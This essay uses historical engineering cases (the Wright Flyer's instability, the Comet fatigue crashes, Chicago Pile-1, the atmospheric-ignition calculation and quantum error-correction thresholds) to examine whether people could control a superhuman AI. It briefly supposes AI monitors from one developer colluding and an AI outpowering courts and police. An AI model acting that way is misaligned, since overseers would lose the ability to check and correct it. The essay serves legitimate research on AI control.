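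The Wrights had a design theory but lacked an explanatory theory of lift. They could calculate whether an aircraft would fly before they built it. Deters and colleagues note that they also worked out their own theory of propellers. This weakens the aeroplane as an example of building first and understanding later, because the 1903 Flyer was the product of two years of measurement and calculation.

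Some theorists had a badly mistaken explanation of lift. Following Newton, they treated air as separate particles that strike the underside of a wing. On this view C is the square of the sine of the wing's angle, or about 0.0076 for a flat wing at 5 degrees. That would have given the Flyer less than 12 pounds of lift. The same formula implied that birds could hardly fly, which was a good reason to distrust it.

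Martin Kutta published the beginnings of a better theory in Germany in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia reached its general form in 1906. Air moves faster over the top of a wing than underneath it. Kutta and Joukowski treated this as a steady stream of air plus a circulation around the wing, and found that

lift per unit of span = ρ V Γ

where ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed and Γ is the strength of the circulation. The air has to leave the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly, and only one value of Γ allows this, so a theorist can calculate lift from the wing's shape and angle.

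Their theory assumed a wing without ends. On a real wing, air spills round the tips from below and reduces the lift. Ludwig Prandtl worked out the loss in 1918–19. For a wing of the best shape, the lift at a given angle is roughly 1 ÷ (1 + 2/A) of what it would be without ends, where A is the span divided by the wing's depth from front to back. The Wrights' 1901 glider had an A of about 3, which gives a factor of 0.6. Their 1902 glider had an A of about 6, which gives 0.75, or a quarter more lift. The Wrights had found the advantage of long, narrow wings in their wind tunnel some 17 years before Prandtl explained it.

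### Unstable but controllable

An aeroplane needed lift, but its pilot also had to keep it level. Abzug and Larrabee, in *Airplane Stability and Control*, cite a modern analysis that found the 1903 Flyer so unstable that hardly anyone but the Wrights could have flown it. The brothers had practised on the 1902 glider.

The Flyer carried its elevator, the surface that tilts the nose up or down, in front of the wings. If a gust raised the nose, the extra lift acted ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity and raised the nose further. In a simplified form,

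J d²θ/dt² = aθ − Kθ

where θ is how far the nose has strayed, J is the aircraft's inertia, a is the strength of the push away from level flight and K is the strength of the pilot's correction with the elevator. Without a pilot K is zero and θ keeps growing. When K is larger than a, the nose comes back.

The equation leaves out the pilot's reaction time. Suppose an error of 1 degree doubles every half-second. It grows to 1.4 degrees if the pilot takes a quarter of a second to react, and to 16 degrees if the pilot takes two seconds. A person can control an unstable machine, or balance a broom on one hand, if they respond faster than the errors grow. This is a reason to worry about people supervising an AI that acts much faster than they do.

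Accounts differ slightly on whether the Wrights meant their aircraft to be unstable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Jewel of the Air* says they deliberately built a machine that would not right itself and relied on mechanical controls, which gave them a great advantage over their rivals. Papachristodoulou and Culick's *Flight Mechanics of the Wright Aircraft 1903-1912* finds that the instability in pitch was an unintended result of putting the elevator in front. Both accounts can be right, because the brothers could choose to rely on the pilot without knowing how much work they were giving him.

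They reduced the problem by trial and error. In 1904 and 1905 they added weight at the nose, which moved the centre of gravity forward, and they kept the front elevator until 1910. George Bryan, a mathematician in Wales, published a full mathematical theory of aircraft stability in 1911, more than seven years after the first powered aeroplane flights. He analysed small disturbances, as Maxwell had done for governors.

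### Learning from gliders and wreckage

The Wrights could learn by trial because their trials were cheap and mostly survivable. Lawrence and Padfield's *Flight Testing Simulations of the Wright 1902 Glider and 1903 Flyer* describes yearly test campaigns from 1900 to 1905, in which the brothers measured each machine's performance and used the results to improve the design. They flew gliders as kites before riding in them, and they glided low over sand. Earlier fliers had little practice. Wilbur Wright estimated in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* that Lilienthal, who died in a crash in 1896, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

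Small models also behaved enough like full-sized wings to be useful. According to NASA's Tom Benson, a lift coefficient measured at 200 miles per hour can't be used to predict lift at twice the speed of sound, because air compresses at high speed and the flow changes. The Wrights flew far too slowly for that to matter. The difference in size mattered somewhat more. Thin wings perform relatively well in small tunnels, and designers kept using them until tests in a larger German tunnel during the First World War showed that thick wings could do better at full size.

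An aeroplane that loses power can glide down to a landing. Newcomb overlooked this when he predicted that almost any breakdown in the air would be fatal, and argued that nobody would use steamships if they sank whenever their engines stopped. Even after a fatal crash, other people could study what had happened. In September 1908 a propeller split on Orville Wright's aeroplane, and the crash killed his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in a powered aeroplane. The Wright brothers traced the cause and changed the design.

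Designers were still learning in this way half a century later, when they had good theories of both lift and stress. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers modified them to address several suspected causes, but not the actual one. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people.

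Investigators then put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate many flights. They used water for the same reason the boiler inspectors of 1852 did. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including the flights the aircraft had already made, the metal tore at the corner of a window. Repeated stress had slowly cracked it, a process engineers call fatigue.

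De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue, and its test cabin had survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had earlier loaded the same cabin to about twice its working pressure, which unintentionally made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service. The two Comets that crashed had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights.

Newcomb's argument about breakdowns resembles Yampolskiy's premise about second chances, but all these failures were recoverable.

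### Looking for an example of control

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could build an aeroplane. The human brain is similar evidence that a machine as intelligent as a person is possible. Equally good evidence that superhuman AI can be controlled would be an agent that keeps a much more capable agent within limits for a long time.

Yampolskiy's judgement that babies do not control their parents seems right in the sense of control used here, though people often suggest them as an example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has cited a baby's influence over its mother as a rare case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A crying baby does get fed, but its parents decide what it eats, when it sleeps and whether it is vaccinated, and it can't replace them if they neglect it. The example does show that a capable agent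 can reliably look after a much weaker one, because evolution made most parents care about their children. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a caring AI.

Voters' control over experts is a better example. Most voters know much less than the officials who manage the currency or the generals who command the army, yet in many countries they can remove a government that employs both. They can do this without understanding the work, partly because rival experts expose each other's mistakes. But the gap in ability is small, since a general is no cleverer than many civilians, and he depends on thousands of soldiers who may refuse an order. Even so, armies have often overthrown elected governments.

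Shareholders likewise use auditors, pay linked to results and the threat of dismissal to control managers who know far more about the company than they do. These controls are imperfect, and managers at Enron, an American energy company, hid its debts until it collapsed in 2001. They work at all largely because shareholders are backed by courts and police, which together are much more powerful than any manager. Owners of a superhuman AI might have no such support, since the AI could outdo the courts and police as well.

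Voters and shareholders rely on people about as capable as the ones they want to control. AI developers could try to copy this by using some AI systems to check others, which is close to what LeCun hopes for. But an auditor is a different person from the manager, with a separate salary and reputation to protect. Two AI systems from the same developer might share the same faults or benefit from cooperating.

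Some parasites come closer to controlling a more capable agent. One fungus makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite into it before dying, which helps the fungus spread its spores. The fungus has no brain, but it controls the ant by acting on its body from the inside. Developers also have access to the inside of an AI. But the fungus controls only a few actions over a few days, its method evolved through an enormous number of failures, and the ant cannot study the infection or redesign itself.

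Birds showed that flight was possible, but none of these examples shows that people could control a superhuman AI. They show that a weaker party can keep control despite a modest gap in ability when it has strong allies, and can keep narrow control despite a wider gap. The lack of a closer example is only weak evidence that control is impossible. Savery and Newcomen built steam engines although no animal runs on steam. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 knew of no natural one and relied on calculation instead.

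## Nuclear chain reactions calculated before they were tried

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor could not learn from crashes as early fliers had, because a chain reaction can run away in seconds. They worked out how to control it before they started it, so the reactor is probably the best historical example for anyone who wants theory to come first. Writers on AI risk often mention two other nuclear calculations, one in which physicists concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere and one in which they badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb.

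### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then to 810, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1, the reaction is steady, and if k is greater than 1, it grows exponentially.

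Some very good physicists doubted that anyone would get that far. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who hoped for power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Enrico Fermi, who later led the reactor project, replied "Nuts!" to Leo Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It). He stayed sceptical almost until he had a chain reaction running.

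But physicists could work out k from heaps far too small to sustain a reaction. They stacked uranium in graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes them better at splitting uranium. They placed a neutron source at one end and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the other. From this they calculated k for an endless stack of the same materials. The American government's official history, in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives the results as 1.07 for uranium metal and 1.03 or 1.04 for uranium oxide, depending on the graphite. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, so it must be large enough for its own k to reach 1. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* counts the first pile to sustain a reaction as the 31st experimental one.

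Measurements could also mislead. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) broke the bomb project into steps and lists understanding graphite separately from acquiring it. In Germany in 1941, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. German physicists relied on scarce heavy water instead and never got a reactor working.

### Why a person could work the controls

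More than 99 per cent of the neutrons from fission are prompt, meaning they appear almost instantly. In a graphite pile, they take about a thousandth of a second to slow down and cause another fission. The remaining 0.65 per cent or so are delayed neutrons, which fragments of the split nucleus release about 13 seconds later on average. Richard Roberts and his colleagues in Washington discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, more than three years before the first reactor ran.

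The speed of a growing reaction depends on the average time between one fission and the next, l. When k is only slightly above 1, roughly

T = l/(k − 1)

where T is the period, the time in which the reaction becomes about 2.7 times as intense. The first reactor had a k of 1.0006. If all its neutrons had been prompt, l would have been 0.001 seconds and T would have been 0.001/0.0006, or about 1.7 seconds. The reaction would have grown about 400-fold every ten seconds, which leaves little time for somebody holding a control rod.

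Delayed neutrons are rare, but they arrive so late that they dominate the average. They add 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, which brings l to nearly 0.09 seconds. T is then about 0.09/0.0006, or 150 seconds, and the reaction takes nearly two minutes to double. The formula is rough, and *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports that the intensity actually doubled about once a minute, which still gave people plenty of time.

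This works only while the reaction needs its delayed neutrons. At k = 1.0006, prompt neutrons alone give a multiplication factor of about 0.994, so without the delayed ones the reaction would die out. Once k passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, a condition called prompt criticality. At k = 1.02, the period would be about 0.07 seconds, and the reaction would grow by a factor of more than half a million in a second. A graphite pile could not explode like an atomic bomb, because its neutrons take too long to slow down, but it could melt or catch fire.

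So the physicists knew that people could control a reactor if they kept k between 1 and about 1.0065. This was partly luck, because control depended on the delayed neutrons that uranium fission happens to produce. The physicists had worked out from theory that these neutrons would make control possible before they had to rely on them.

### Stacking the pile

Fermi's group assembled Chicago Pile-1 in a racket court under a university stadium in the autumn of 1942. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the unfinished pile, and every morning they measured the radioactivity that neutrons had produced in it. In his report, Fermi called this radioactivity A and the pile's effective radius R. If the pile's materials had been only just good enough to sustain a reaction at infinite size, R²/A would have stayed the same as the pile grew. Instead it fell steadily, and would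 reach zero when k reached 1.

| Layers | Foil activity, A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two values reaches zero just before the 56th layer. The group stopped at 57.

Well before that point they had put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. They took the strips out once a day to check progress. Any one strip was enough to keep k below 1. They also had two safety rods, which electromagnets held out of the pile. If the reaction passed a set limit, the magnets released the rods and weights pulled them in.

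On the afternoon of 2 December 1942, Fermi ordered the last cadmium rod pulled another 12 inches out of the pile. According to the Nuclear Museum, he told Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, that this time the reaction would sustain itself. It did, and reached about half a watt. The safety rods went in after 28 minutes. Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* says Fermi ordered them in, but according to Fermi's own report, the automatic device inserted them.

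The pile was easy to run. When a rod was one centimetre from its balance point, the intensity took about four hours to change appreciably. Operators could hold it steady by hand, occasionally moving the rod a centimetre or two, mostly to make up for changes in atmospheric pressure. Ten days later they ran the pile at 200 watts, and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

The advance calculations had been slightly wrong, though, and in the dangerous direction. The pile reached k = 1 at three-quarters of the height predicted by the most cautious estimates. Fermi concluded that the small experiments had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. That error was at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded 1, and about half the margin before prompt criticality. If each further layer had added another 0.0006, ten more would have used up that margin once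 the cadmium was out, and the most cautious estimates called for about nineteen more. The group used theory to decide what to measure and to interpret a falling R²/A, but it also needed the nightly measurements to know when to stop.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller's calculations in 1942 suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might trigger runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei might collide hard enough to fuse, and the energy released might heat the nitrogen around them until it fused too. Teller, one of the physicists planning the bomb, took the problem to Hans Bethe and others. Bethe soon dismissed the idea, but Compton took it seriously.

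Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the answer in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion. An earlier report, from 1943, apparently existed, and the reasoning before Trinity was probably similar. The report of 1946 compares two rates:

net heating = energy released by fusion − energy lost as radiation

If the losses are larger at every temperature, the hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction cannot spread. Most of the loss is radiation that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the air nearby.

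Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought any common form of the reaction could yield. Even so, radiation losses were thousands of times larger than the energy gains at lower temperatures. They found it disquieting that the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose. Its lowest value was 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees.

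A margin of 1.6 is small, but no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because the products of fusion would escape from a smaller region before sharing their energy. By the report's figures, heating that much air would take the energy from completely fissioning about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material. At most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy might heat the air in this way, so the real requirement was more like 150,000 tonnes, compared with the roughly one kilogram that split in the Trinity bomb.

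Konopinski and his colleagues concluded that nobody could reasonably expect the reaction to spread. But they left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that there was not the remotest possibility that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier by comparison.

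In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, ruled out ignition of either the atmosphere or the oceans. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Many retellings say that the scientists put the odds of destroying the world at three in a million. The number comes from Compton, who told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that he would have stopped the project if the odds had been higher, and that the calculations had put them slightly lower. His account is hard to reconcile with the 1946 report, which compares rates of heating and cooling and gives no probability. Bethe insisted in 1976 that ignition was impossible. Compton may have remembered a limit he had set himself, or he may have misremembered the whole episode. In either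 case, the figure is poor evidence of what the physicists believed in 1945.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says that the bomb's designers expected a yield of five or six megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout fell on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

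The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel. Forty per cent of its lithium was lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so it can also feed the explosion.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Both work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They agree that physicists knew little about this reaction before the test, and that the accepted estimate of how often it happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern programs, lithium-7 made little difference to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results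 with that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original designers had poor data on how materials behave at extreme pressures, though they say the real reason may never be fully understood. Their paper gives the conclusion without the simulations, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

Bravo's designers may therefore have considered every important effect but used a wrong number, whereas the designer of the Tacoma Narrows bridge left out a whole effect. Bravo's designers were among the most expert people in the world, and they were still wrong by a factor of about 2.5 in predicting the yield.

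An error that large would have wiped out the margin of 1.6 in the ignition report. It would hardly have mattered to the other margin, since a bomb of about one kilogram is far below the amount needed, whether that is 60,000 tonnes or 150,000. The ignition problem was also easier in one respect, because Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show that one rate stayed below another. They could push each doubtful number towards danger and check whether the conclusion still held. Bravo's designers needed a best estimate of the yield, which an error in either direction made wrong.

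### What writers on AI risk make of these cases

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the pile to argue that understanding should come first. Fermi's group worked in the middle of a city without a containment building, and the essay credits their understanding, rather than visible safety measures, with avoiding disaster. Inspectors and handbooks would have been little use to people who didn't know what a chain reaction was. The essay imagines two such people arguing over a heap of mysteriously warm bricks. One says that the heap must be safe because every self-reinforcing process reaches a limit somewhere. The other replies that a bullet's speed has a limit too. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers are in roughly this position, and very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well as Fermi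 understood neutrons.

The essay is right that Fermi knew about the danger in advance, and that nobody could have chosen sensible precautions without that knowledge. It is less fair to the precautions, which included several independent ways to stop the reaction and daily checks that caught an error in the pile's predicted size. The essay gives the pile a doubling time of two minutes, twice the figure in Fermi's report, although both could be right if the last rod was not fully out during the first run.

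The essay concedes that Fermi might have been wrong, and mentions Castle Bravo as the sort of surprise he could have met. It gives the lithium-7 explanation, which Bates and Chadwick reject. If they are right, Bravo is weaker evidence of danger from unknown phenomena, but equally good evidence that experts can miscalculate.

Ord makes the second use of it in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He compares the ignition calculation with the one for Bravo and observes that physicists got one right and one wrong. He does not conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50 per cent, only that nobody should stake humanity's future on a record like that. He had developed the underlying point in 2010 with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When an argument implies that a disaster is extremely unlikely, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument is flawed:

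P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose, for illustration, that an argument puts the risk at one in a billion if it is sound, but it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of about one in 100,000, ten thousand times larger than the risk if the argument is sound. The same calculation would apply to a proof that people can control a superhuman AI, so requiring a proof cannot by itself remove the risk. An independent check, like the one Livermore did for Bates and Chadwick, reduces the chance of a flaw.

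Others cite the ignition story as an example of recklessness. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran its test anyway. He feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar risks. His fear may be justified, but the example doesn't support it well. The worry was about nitrogen, and the physicists had looked for ways it could ignite and found strong reasons to think it could not. If AI developers had an argument that strong about their own systems, much of the present dispute would be settled.

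The pile only partly supports the demand for theory first. Fermi had a design theory for one pile, at very low power, with rods that he had already tested, but no proof that people could control every possible reactor forever. Later reactors were much harder to control. Engineers had understood delayed neutrons for more than forty years when the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986. Operators pressed the emergency shutdown button when the reactor was already in a dangerous state. Because the control rods had graphite sections below the absorber, their first effect was to raise k in part of the core, and the reactor destroyed itself within seconds.

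The larger difficulty in applying the example to AI is that physicists already knew most of the relevant physics in 1942 and could measure the rest safely. A neutron behaves the same way in a small heap as in a large one, so 30 harmless piles gave them a fair idea of what the 31st would do. They also knew that they had to watch k, and at what value of k the pile's behaviour would change. AI developers can predict some things about a large model from smaller ones, such as how well it will predict text. But nobody has found a number like k for control, which developers could measure in a weak system to calculate how much more capable it could become before they lost control of it.

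## Quantum error correction proved before it was built

Fermi's pile ran only briefly on its first day, but Yampolskiy and Ellen are asking about control that never fails. Ellen expects errors to build up faster than engineers can correct them. Designers of early computers had the same worry, and physicists faced a harder version in the 1990s, when several thought noise would ruin any long calculation on a quantum computer. Theorists proved in 1996 that error correction could prevent this, nearly three decades before Google demonstrated the effect with a leading design.

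### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design some of the first electronic computers, made the worry precise. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, considered a memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1 by passing a signal round a loop. If the cell has a chance ε of flipping the signal on each pass, the chance that it holds the right value after s passes is

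½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s

With ε at 0.5 per cent, this is 68 per cent after 100 passes. After 1,000 it is practically 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. Any error rate above zero leads to the same result if nothing corrects the errors. Gács (1986) drew the practical lesson that stored information "must be actively maintained".

Von Neumann's remedy was voting. Three copies of a machine do the same job, and a further part passes on the majority's answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the vote-counting part fails with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is

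ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. With η at 5 per cent and ε at 0.5 per cent, one vote reduces the error to 1.2 per cent and a second to 0.54 per cent. But if the vote-counting part fails more than one time in six, repeated voting drives the error towards 50 per cent.

Voting can't make a result more reliable than the last part that handles it. To get round this, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires, and counted the bundle as a 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires carried a signal and as a 0 if at most 7 per cent did. Extra parts kept pushing each bundle back towards having all or none of its wires carry a signal. If the parts fail 0.5 per cent of the time, the chance of a malfunction is about 3 per cent with 1,000 wires in a bundle, 6 in a million with 5,000, and 3 in ten billion with 10,000, according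 to an editor's recalculation. The method works only if the parts fail less than about 1.07 per cent of the time.

Von Neumann also considered the scheme impractical, because a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He admitted that it was unrealistic to assume every part had the same fixed chance of failing, regardless of what had happened before. Unless something kept shuffling the wires, a machine might retain its errors and perpetuate them, which is close to what Ellen fears.

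### Why physicists doubted the quantum computer

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a weighted blend of both, called a superposition, though measuring it gives only one or the other. A thousand qubits can be in a blend of about 10^300 strings of 0s and 1s. A quantum computer changes the weights so that wrong answers cancel, like waves that are out of step, and a measurement probably gives the right answer. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that such a machine could factor large numbers far faster than any known method, and so break much of the encryption then in use.

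The cancellation fails if the surroundings disturb the blend, for instance when a qubit gives off a stray photon. Physicists call this decoherence. In *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers*, Unruh calculated in 1994 how long a quantum memory could avoid it. He found that beyond a time set by the temperature, isolating the memory better brings little benefit. He estimated that a machine one degree above absolute zero would have to run about as fast as light waves oscillate to factor a 1,000-bit number. Repeating the calculation until one run survived would not help, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the number. Unruh called this a weak limit, and he did not consider correcting the errors, since nobody yet knew how.

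Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist whose principle Lawrence uses in his argument about superintelligence, had a more general objection. A digital computer keeps restoring each signal to 0 or 1, so small deviations never build up. But the weights in a qubit can take any value, so a slightly wrong weight looks as valid as the right one.

In August 1996, Haroche and Raimond's *Quantum Computing* estimated what real equipment would need. Each qubit has to stay undisturbed for roughly as many gate operations as the number of qubits times the number of operations in the calculation. Factoring even a four-bit number would take about 20,000 operations on 20 qubits, so each qubit would have to last for 400,000 operations. For a 400-bit number, it would have to last for about 400 billion, which would have taken a year with the gates of the time. They also argued that a qubit could never last for much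 more than 3 million operations with one common kind of gate, because a stronger laser makes the gate faster but also disturbs the qubit more.

### Shor's code and the threshold theorem

Von Neumann's method of keeping three copies does not work for qubits, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown qubit, and measuring it to check for errors destroys its superposition. Aharonov and Ben-Or recall in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* that some scientists thought protecting quantum information would be impossible, partly because of the ban on copying.

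Shor found a way round this in 1995 by spreading the state of one qubit over nine. The idea is easier to see with three qubits in a blend of 000 and 111. The machine checks whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. These checks don't reveal whether any qubit is 0 or 1, so the blend survives. If the first pair disagrees and the second pair agrees, the first qubit has flipped, and the machine flips it back.

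A qubit can also undergo a phase flip, which reverses the sign of one weight and makes waves reinforce each other when they should cancel. Shor therefore used three groups of three qubits. Checks within a group find ordinary flips, and comparisons between groups find phase flips.

This also answers much of Landauer's objection. Any error in a single qubit is a combination of four possibilities: no change, an ordinary flip, a phase flip, or both flips. Checking for errors forces the qubits into one of the four. A tiny deviation therefore usually disappears, and occasionally becomes a complete flip that the machine can correct. In *Quantum Information is Physical*, DiVincenzo and Loss credited Landauer with pushing them and others to ask the right questions.

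Haroche and Raimond knew about these schemes and were not persuaded. They wrote that the machine would have to detect every error, and that imperfect correcting operations would add more errors. They expected correction to become extremely difficult beyond a few gates "unless some unforeseen new physics is discovered". Ellen's argument about AI has the same structure.

No new physics was needed. In 1996 several groups, including Aharonov and Ben-Or, proved the threshold theorem. Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, later gave a proof for codes that correct only one error. Simplified, the argument goes as follows:

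1. Suppose each operation fails with probability p. Replace each qubit with a block of qubits, and each operation with a short procedure that acts on blocks and then checks them. Design the procedure so that one fault anywhere in it, including in the checks, does no lasting harm.
2. The procedure now fails only if it suffers at least two faults. If there are A pairs of places where two faults would be fatal, the chance of failure is at most about Ap².
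3. Call 1/A the threshold, p_th. The new failure rate is p²/p_th, which is smaller than p if p is below p_th.
4. Treat each block as a single, more reliable qubit, and repeat the process.

After k layers the failure rate is

p_k = p_th (p/p_th)^(2^k)

With p = 0.001 and p_th = 0.01, one layer gives a failure rate of 10^-4, two layers give 10^-6 and three give 10^-10. With p = 0.02, above the threshold, the first layer raises the rate to 0.04 and the second to 0.16. Haroche and Raimond were right about machines above the threshold. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, describes the threshold as the minimum standard that experiments must reach, so the theorem also gave engineers a target error rate.

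The number of qubits needed rises slowly as calculations get longer. Three layers of Shor's code need 729 qubits for each protected qubit, plus some extra qubits for the error checks. In *Quantum Computing*, a December 1996 reply to the sceptics, Preskill used a seven-qubit code. With that code, squaring the length of a calculation, say from a million steps to a million million, makes each block only about seven times larger.

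Yampolskiy overlooks the difference between a fault and a failure in his comparison with a machine that can never fail. If each of the 729 qubits has a fault in 0.1 per cent of steps, about half of all steps include at least one fault, yet the protected qubit fails only about once in ten billion steps. The theorem covers a calculation of any length chosen in advance, but because the protected qubit can still fail, an endless calculation would need more layers from time to time.

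Quantum error correction doesn't break the laws of thermodynamics, because the computer needs a steady supply of fresh qubits and gives off waste heat. It works once the hardware's error rate falls below a threshold, whereas conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine however small its losses are.

### What the theorem assumes

The usual proofs rely on these assumptions:

- The failure rate of each operation stays below the threshold however large the machine becomes.
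- Faults in different places and at different times are independent, or any connection between them fades exponentially with distance and time.
- The machine can work on many qubits at once, because otherwise errors build up in the qubits waiting for attention.
- The machine can discard used qubits and replace them with fresh ones.

Preskill called the assumption that errors are independent very strong, and essential. If the chance of one fault is one in a million, the theorem requires the chance of two faults in the same block to be around one in a trillion. An event that hits many qubits together invalidates that calculation. Errors that always push in the same direction are also dangerous, because they add up faster than random ones. Preskill estimated that a threshold of 10^-5 for random errors might shrink to 10^-10 for these errors in the worst case, but he thought engineers could find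 their cause and remove it.

Better theory has made the first assumption much easier to satisfy. Aharonov and Ben-Or calculated a threshold of about one fault in a million operations, and Aliferis and colleagues raised the proven figure to about 27 in a million. Both proofs assume that distant qubits can interact. When each qubit can interact only with its neighbours, thresholds for many codes drop to 10 in a million or less, according to *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010). The surface code, which lays qubits out in a grid, has a much higher threshold. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put it between 0.5 and 1.1 per cent, depending on the details of the noise. The gap between the proven and simulated thresholds comes partly from better codes and partly from the proofs' conservative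 estimates.

### The experiments of 2024 to 2026

Google Quantum AI and Collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, directly tested the prediction that, below the threshold, a larger code is more reliable even though it has more parts that can go wrong. A surface code's "distance" measures its size. A code of distance 5 can correct any two errors in a block, and one of distance 7 can correct any three. Each increase of two in the distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest version used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle of correction.

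That is still about one error every 700 cycles, or more than a thousand errors a second. If the factor of 2.14 held, a code of distance 27, with about 1,500 qubits, would make one error roughly every 1.5 seconds. The machine also only stored a qubit, which is easier than calculating with it.

To look for rarer problems, the team ran a simpler code that protects against only one kind of flip, at distances up to 29. About once an hour, or once in three billion cycles, something caused errors in many qubits at once. Preskill's warning covered this kind of event. Enlarging the code won't remove it, so engineers have to find the cause.

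A second group, which includes the physicist Jian-Wei Pan, has since reported an experiment below the surface code's threshold. *Error Resilience of Fracton Codes and Near Saturation of Code-Capacity Threshold* (2025) cites this experiment alongside Google's. Pan's group used microwaves to suppress leakage, in which a qubit leaves its two working states. Leakage was on Preskill's list of objections in 1996. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026), which studies a different family of codes, puts their threshold at about 1 per cent and the error rate of current processors at about 0.1 per cent, the same figures as in the worked example above.

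### Endless generations of AI

The same arithmetic applies to a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last. Let p_n be the chance that people lose control of generation n, given that they have kept control until then. The chance of keeping control through the first N generations is

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

What happens as N grows depends on how quickly the chances fall.

| Chance of losing control in generation n | Control kept for 100 generations | Control kept for ever |
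|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% | 0% |
| 1% divided by n | 95% | 0% |
| 1% divided by n² | 98% | 98% |
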